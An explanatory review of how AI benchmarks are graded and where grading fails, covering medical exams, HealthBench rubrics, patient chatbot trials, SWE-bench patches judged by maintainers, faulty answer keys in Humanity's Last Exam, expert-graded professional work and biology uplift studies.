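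The models' mistakes looked more human. When they answered wrongly, they picked the candidates' most popular wrong answer 63.7% of the time, close to the 64.9% expected from how plausible candidates found each option. García-Hidalgo and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and their simulation rules out one simple account of the data, not every account that uses a single scale of difficulty. Their funder sells a medical chatbot, but they left the chatbot out of the main analysis, and it scored 80.4%, lower than any of the 12 configurations.

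### Changing the exam questions

A stress test changes a question and measures how far the score falls. The score may fall because the model lacked the ability all along, or because the change created a different task. The best way to tell is to work out what a competent doctor would do with the new version.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues cite work in which models shown only the answer options, without the question, did better than chance. The options can contain clues. On the Spanish exams, always choosing the longest option gives a score of 34.6%, compared with 25% for random guessing. But when they allowed for how hard each question was for people, García-Hidalgo and colleagues found no clear sign that models did better where such clues pointed to the right answer, so a model that can guess from the options alone may not do so when it also has the question.

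Wen, Lu and colleagues altered questions from four medical benchmarks in several ways and tested eight models on them. They chose 100 questions that all five of their larger models had answered correctly, and a separate set for the smaller models. When they shuffled the answer options, the larger models mostly still chose the right answer, but the smaller ones often did not. This is good evidence of a weakness, because the order of the options has no medical significance. The smaller models did better when the researchers reworded the questions, which suggests that they had the knowledge but had memorised the answers to the familiar versions.

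The researchers also removed the right option, which made "none of the above" the correct answer. Every model made substantially more mistakes, even when "none of the above" was a listed option. When only the instructions mentioned it, most models answered correctly less than 40% of the time.

Wen, Lu and colleagues call this a dangerous limitation, since a doctor may consult a model when none of the obvious diagnoses is right. The concern is reasonable, but the test also changes the task. If a question asks for the best treatment and the standard drug has been removed from the options, a model that picks a weaker alternative may be following the usual exam convention of choosing the best option available. The researchers expect people to do well on the altered questions but didn't test any people. Without doctors' scores on those questions, we can't tell how much of the drop is specific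 to models.

Withholding images can reveal that a benchmark's questions are answerable without them. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports tests of six models on questions that combine a short case with a scan or photograph. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. It could therefore answer most of these questions from the text, from clues or from memory, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can read scans. Scores on a similar set from the journal *JAMA* changed little when the images were removed.

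A model's score can depend on whether its answers are graded by question or by case. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* (Cha, Zhao and Zong, 2026) used 189 cases from China's licensing exam, each with two to four questions. GPT-4o answered 83.5% of the questions correctly but got every question right in only 65.6% of the cases. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 89.9% and 79.9%.

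Requiring every answer in a case to be right would produce these drops even if the models had no particular trouble with whole cases. A model that answers each question correctly 90% of the time, independently, will get three in a row right 0.9³ = 73% of the time. Cha and colleagues calculated that independent errors alone would give case scores of 64.4% for GPT-4o and 76.6% for DeepSeek-R1, slightly below the actual results. They also asked each question in a separate conversation, so the models never had to carry a diagnosis through to a treatment. The case score is useful to someone who needs every step to be right, but it isn't evidence of a weakness beyond errors on individual questions.

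### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment from Oxford with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read everyday medical scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. They chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that might explain their choice.

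Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used one of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group contributed 600 responses.

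The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group was better at naming a relevant condition than the people who used models. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of up to about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care, which 43% of responses overall got right.

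Part of the gap in identifying conditions may come from the scoring. A response counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, so a model that listed many had an advantage over participants, who listed 1.33 on average. Scoring for the level of care doesn't have this problem, because every answer was one of five options. On that measure, GPT-4o and Command R+ did significantly better alone than people did with them. Llama 3 also did better alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

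Information was lost both when people described their symptoms and when they chose among the conditions the models suggested. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, compared with 94.7% of its responses to the full scenario. People often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. When a model did mention a relevant condition, at most about half of people then listed one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and the conditions people chose were correct only slightly more often.

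The models also made mistakes. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean, Payne and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The scores were largely uncorrelated with how people did in the matching scenarios, and in several cases the MedQA score was above 80% while the human score was below 20%. Some scenarios had very few matching questions (only six for tinnitus), which would weaken any correlation, but gaps that large are hard to attribute to noise.

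They also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their choices were also too uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. A developer who relied on them would have overestimated how well the product worked and learned little about which scenarios confused people.

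The study's percentages are a poor guide to current products. It used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions and give clearer advice. The participants were also imagining an illness, so they couldn't check how they felt when a model asked about a symptom. The finding about method is more durable, because a model's score on a complete written case doesn't reflect what a patient chooses to mention or believe.

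### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, replaces exam questions with 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health worker. According to Gong and colleagues, 262 physicians who between them had practised in 60 countries wrote its 48,562 scoring criteria. *ExecRubrics* (2026) explains that each criterion applies to a particular request and is worth a number of points. The model writes the next response in the conversation, and an LLM judge decides which criteria the response meets.

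An invented rubric for a message about chest pain shows how this works:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the person to call an ambulance | 10 |
| Explains that it could be a heart attack | 5 |
| Asks about other symptoms | 3 |
| Uses plain language | 2 |

A response that says only "Call an ambulance now" earns 12 of the 20 points, or 60%. A clear and thorough response that never mentions an ambulance earns 10 points, or 50%, even though it could lead to the person's death. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that omissions and false reassurance can do far more harm than other errors. The point values partly reflect this, but a few dangerous responses can still go unnoticed in an average over thousands of conversations, so o3's score of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of its advice was safe.

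The rubrics are still a clear improvement on multiple choice. They give credit for asking a useful question or explaining a risk, and they show why a response lost points. The validity of the scores depends on physicians agreeing about two things. The first is whether a response meets a criterion, which is harder to agree on when the wording is vague. *ExecRubrics* cites evidence that raters interpret vague criteria differently or fall back on their overall impression. The second is whether the criteria and points are right. Two physicians could agree that a response "asks about other symptoms" but disagree about whether it should have done so in an emergency.

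*ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese benchmark of the same type, says that HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as its only grader and that OpenAI checked it afterwards against physicians' agreement. That check tests the grading but can't validate the rubrics, because GPT-4.1 and the physicians use the same criteria. ClinConsensus itself uses two judges, one trained under physicians' supervision, and sets 30 criteria per case.

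A longer response has more chances to meet criteria, so length can raise a rubric score as it can raise a preference score. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 conversations with clinicians, adjusts its scores for length. This adjustment has the same problem as Arena's style control, because some good advice takes more words. *InclusionMed* also describes PhysicianBench, in which a model works through tasks in electronic health records. A program checks some results directly, such as whether the record ends up in the right state, which leaves less for a judge to decide. Rubrics cover the reasoning and the written notes.

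### Comparisons with clinicians

Models sometimes do better than clinicians even on realistic tasks. *MentalHospital* (2026) reports a test in which 12 language models, eight psychiatric experts and 14 medical trainees dealt with simulated psychiatric patients. On five objective measures of clinical skill, the trainees scored an average of 27 points higher than the strongest specialised medical model, and the experts 37 points higher. Ratings of the quality of their work were more mixed:

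| Rating | Experts | Best models |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing | 4.25 | 3.72 |
| Clinical notes | 4.01 | 3.89 |
| Treatment | 2.96 | 3.48 |
| Diagnostic rigour | 2.54 | 3.14 |
| Expressed empathy | 1.22 | 2.16 |

The table compares the experts as a group with the best of 12 models, which favours the models. The patients were also simulated, and the Oxford study found that simulated patients can be a poor substitute for real people. Still, the results cast doubt on using a single score for "clinical ability". A clinic could reasonably try one of these models for help with treatment plans, but it would have much less reason to let the model interview patients.

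Most hospitals would give a model to a doctor rather than use it alone, but the doctor's involvement doesn't guarantee a better result. Bean, Payne and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model by itself. They cite a similar result for radiologists reading chest X-rays with an AI system. The models did well by themselves, but giving them to doctors may not improve the doctors' diagnoses by the same amount. To find out how much a model helps, a hospital would have to compare doctors who have it with doctors who don't, on its own patients.

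## Work that only experts can grade

Medical researchers can compare a model's advice with what doctors decided about real patients. Most other expert work leaves no such record, so a qualified person has to judge whether a proof is sound or a contract protects the client. Few people can do this, their time is expensive, and they often disagree.

Benchmark makers can avoid the problem by choosing only tasks that are easy to mark. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) told its reviewers to score questions such as "Give a proof of..." or "Explain why..." zero, because it had no proper way to evaluate the answers. The rule is sensible for an exam that software marks, but it excludes much of what mathematicians do.

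### Patches that pass their tests

SWE-bench Verified marks a patch, which is a proposed change to a program, by running tests on it. The maintainers of an open-source project decide which patches to merge into it, and they also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two standards. (PRs, or pull requests, are the form in which developers submit patches.)

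Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them which patches came from models, although they may have recognized some by their style. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to adjust for this.

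On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 points higher than their acceptance rates before this adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, but the share calculated from the adjusted averages is closer to 42%.

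The adjustment is based on only 47 human patches, so their true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and the adjusted gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could reflect a strict reviewer as easily as a demanding project.

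Some rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and better tests might have caught these failures. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A model could probably avoid many of these quality problems with better instructions or a chance to respond to comments, which human developers usually get. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

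METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. This is questionable, because OpenAI found that many of these tests are too strict. METR had maintainers review some failed patches for 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. Correcting for errors at that rate hardly changed the results.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller comparison, is better known for finding that none of 15 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet was ready to merge. METR's own researchers judged the patches, only four of which had passed the tests. Even if half of all patches that pass the tests were ready to merge, a sample of four would include none that were about 6% of the time.

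The same researchers estimated how long a person would need to fix each patch, which is more informative than a yes-or-no verdict. Patches that had passed the tests needed an average of 26 minutes of fixing, on a set of tasks that had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. These rough estimates suggest that a patch can fail review and still save someone much of the work.

Cognition, which sells a coding agent, has since turned maintainers' standards into a benchmark with written criteria. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports in *FrontierCode* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the benchmark's hardest subset in June 2026, at 13.4%. That subset is a poor guide to ordinary tasks, so the score doesn't show how often maintainers would reject the model's everyday work.

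### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions, written by nearly 1,000 contributors in over a hundred subjects. To get a short-answer question accepted, a contributor had to show that several leading models all got it wrong. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers.

This filter also lets through questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and the models were marked wrong on all of them, those 3,500 would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers. The real share is unknown, partly because contributors could try several versions of a question.

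The reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes, so they left many answers unchecked. The limit is understandable, since spending even five minutes on each of 13,000 questions would take about 1,080 hours.

Faults can be concentrated in a benchmark's hardest questions. In an audit of a bioengineering benchmark, *BioEVAL* (2026), reviewers recommended changing or removing 16 of the 20 hardest questions they examined, compared with five of 20 others.

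FutureHouse, an organisation that develops AI for scientific research, examined HLE's biology and chemistry questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports its conclusion that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading. Phan and colleagues then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and got a lower figure:

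| Reviewers | Subjects | Share | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | About 29% | Answer wrong or misleading |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% | At least one expert disagreed |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18% | Experts disagreed under the full review process |
| Phan and colleagues | All | 15.4% | Experts disagreed under the full review process |

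The full process used several reviewers and let each question's contributor reply to objections. Phan and colleagues say this was necessary because one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others doubted. They add that some questions draw on contributors' own unpublished experiments. An outside expert might wrongly reject an answer based on such experiments, but nobody except the contributor can confirm it. Contributors also had reasons to defend their questions, since accepted questions earned them co-authorship and, for the best 550, a prize of $500 or $5,000.

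Counting every question that at least one expert objects to doesn't give the true error rate, and neither does counting only those that a majority objects to. Suppose three experts review each question. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound answer, at least one will object to 27% of sound answers, while a majority will object to only 3%. But if only one expert in three knows enough to notice a particular kind of fault, a majority will catch it just 26% of the time, while at least one will catch it 70% of the time. A single objection is therefore a good reason to investigate a question before calling it wrong.

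### Repairing the questions

Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They approved 668 questions as they stood and revised 1,143, using two independent teams of experts and a final decision by a third group. They left 689 unresolved.

Judging by model scores, the revisions changed the wording or answer of roughly a quarter of the exam's questions. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose by 29.9 points on those questions and by 7.8 points on the full exam. If the whole gain came from those questions, they make up 7.8 / 29.9, or about 26%, of the exam. The other models' scores imply between 24% and 29%. This is a better estimate of the share of faulty questions than the 46% suggested by the total of 1,143 revisions, because some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score.

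Zhai and colleagues used answers from leading models as evidence when checking the questions, which may have made the revised key agree with models too readily. Alibaba also makes one of the seven models in the published comparison, but that model gained 8.2 points, less than most. The seven models kept the same order, except that the new scores broke a tie.

Faults in mathematics and biology usually turned out to be definite errors, while most of the doubtful answers in engineering and the humanities remained unresolved. This difference partly reflects Zhai and colleagues' decision not to attempt repairs in fields where they thought correctness was too hard to settle.

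Two audits of physics answers differed widely in how many they could settle. Zhai and colleagues could not settle about two-thirds or more of the physics answers they doubted, but *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a definite verdict on all 98 answers marked wrong in a test on 202 physics questions from HLE. It attributed 86 of them to faults in the benchmark, four to the grader and eight to the model.

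If these verdicts are right, dropping the 86 questions and correcting the grader's mistakes would raise the score from 51% to 93%. This method can only raise a score, because nobody rechecks answers that matched a faulty key. Even so, the errors it found make the original 51% almost useless as a measure of physics knowledge. The same paper reports benchmark errors in 30 of 50 expert-written questions on condensed matter theory.

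### Correct answers and sound reasoning

Even with a correct answer key, a grader can't tell from a model's final answer how the model reached it. Someone asked for the sum of a long series might prove a formula, or might calculate the first few terms and guess the pattern. Either method could give the right number, but guessing the pattern doesn't prove that the number is right.

This problem arose with GSM8K in 2021 and remains with much stronger models and harder questions. For *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), 21 experts with doctorates checked 300 solutions by leading models for shortcuts that avoided the reasoning a question was meant to test. The estimated share of shortcuts was 46% in mathematics, 33% in chemistry and 27% in physics. If a model scored 90% in mathematics and 46% of its correct answers used shortcuts, it would have answered only about 49% of the questions correctly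 with the intended reasoning.

Whether a shortcut matters depends on the claim being made about the model. An engineer who needs a number may not care how the model found it, if it is right. A mathematician who wants to know whether the model can prove new theorems does care, because a new theorem has no known answer to check the model's work against.

Only one expert judged each solution, so the labels don't show how often two experts would agree about what counts as a shortcut. An automated auditor did badly in chemistry, agreeing with the expert on 63.6% of solutions (kappa 0.16). Either the auditor was unreliable or the experts' labels were inconsistent, and it would take a second expert to tell which.

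Grading full proofs takes more work than spotting shortcuts, because the grader has to follow every step of an argument that may be unlike any in the marking scheme. Mathematicians can avoid some of this work by having a model write its proof in a formal language that a program such as Lean can check. An expert still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original theorem, but that is usually much quicker than checking the proof.

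### Research graded by the original authors

Research has no answer key, and peer reviewers are overworked and inconsistent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) introduces "shadow evaluations", in which an AI agent receives the central question of a strong but unpublished paper and the people who wrote the paper grade the agent's work. They know the question unusually well, and the agent can't have read their answer because it is unpublished.

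The researchers tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers. The agents would have scored high on a benchmark that tested only whether the code ran.

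Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The graders had also spent months on their own approach and might have undervalued a different one. Having an independent specialist grade the same work would test for this bias, but it would add to the cost of an already expensive method.

### Office and legal work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to measure how well models do ordinary professional work. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. Other professionals compared a model's finished work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that the best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality.

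Disagreement between graders makes this kind of result look better for the weaker side. Suppose that the human's work is really better in 80% of cases, and graders recognise the better work 70% of the time. The model will then win

$$0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 38\%$$

of the comparisons, although its work is better in only 20% of cases. If the graders chose at random, the model would win 50% and appear equal to the expert. A reader therefore needs to know how often two professionals agree on the same pair before interpreting a win rate close to 50%.

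Comparing finished work also leaves out much of an office job. An accountant may have to ask a client for missing figures, notice that two departments use different definitions, and revise a report after a meeting. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when the task included more context, but finding that context is often part of the job. METR suspects that its findings about software patches also apply to benchmarks such as GDPval when people use them to predict performance in real workflows.

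An employer also can't work out from a win rate how much time a model would save. If a task takes a professional seven hours, checking the model's attempt takes one hour, and half of the attempts are good enough, the average time per task falls to 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 hours, assuming the professional redoes the rest. The saving shrinks if checking takes longer. It could disappear if the professional approves a report with a serious error that someone has to deal with months later.

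Legal work is also hard to grade because a correct answer can become wrong when the law changes. HLE therefore instructs contributors to date legal questions, for example "as of 2024". This solves the problem for factual questions but not for legal advice, where two good lawyers may recommend different levels of risk. If the experts used to validate an LLM judge such as PLawBench's weigh risk differently, the judge can match their average without applying any one expert's standard.

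### Biology tests and laboratory work

Knowledge tests may also be a poor guide to how much a model helps people in practice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their accuracy was about 3.4 times as high. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which novices without models scored slightly higher.

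*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory with either language models or only the internet to help them. Four of the 77 novices with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

The result is very uncertain because there were so few successes. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 points worse with a model to 6 points better. Access to a model could have cut the odds of success to a fifth or tripled them. The trial therefore provides no evidence of a benefit, but a large one remains possible.

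These results don't establish that models help with written questions but not with laboratory work. The 95% interval for the odds ratio on the computer-based tests was 2.63 to 6.87, which slightly overlaps the range for the laboratory, and the participants and tasks differed. The difference may still be real, because a written explanation can't steady a novice's hand or show that a cell culture looks unhealthy. Giving the same people both kinds of task would be a fairer test of whether one predicts the other. The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, so it didn't measure how much current ones would help.

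### What better grading costs

Each of the usual remedies improves a different part of the process:

| Remedy | Main cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Several graders | Expert time for every extra judgement | How much the score depends on the grader |
| Adjudication | Further expert time on each dispute | Whether an objection survives discussion |
| Rubric | Expert time to write the criteria | Which requirements the work fails |
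| Outcome measure | A trial, or following the work after delivery | Whether the work helped |

Adding a second grader, at least for a sample of the work, is usually the best first step. It would have helped to interpret both the pytest results and the experts' labels of shortcuts. Adjudication can correct mistakes that two independent graders can only reveal, but it takes much longer, and Zhai and colleagues still left 28% of HLE's questions unresolved. Rubrics are easy to reuse, but any mistake in their criteria is repeated every time, so somebody should check them against experts' overall judgements of the same work.

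Statistical checks can save expert time by picking out the most suspicious questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks whether models that succeed on one question also tend to succeed on the others. If models that do well on the rest of a test tend to fail a particular question, its answer key may be wrong. The researchers used this method to choose 50 questions per benchmark for expert review, which found 16 more invalid questions in one benchmark that others had already corrected. Benchmark makers should also have experts review a random sample, because a list of suspicious questions can't show how common errors are in the whole test.

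Outcome measures come closest to what a user wants to know, but they can require a very large number of participants when success is rare. The laboratory trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. Recording how far each person got would need fewer participants, but experts would have to decide which partial results count as progress.
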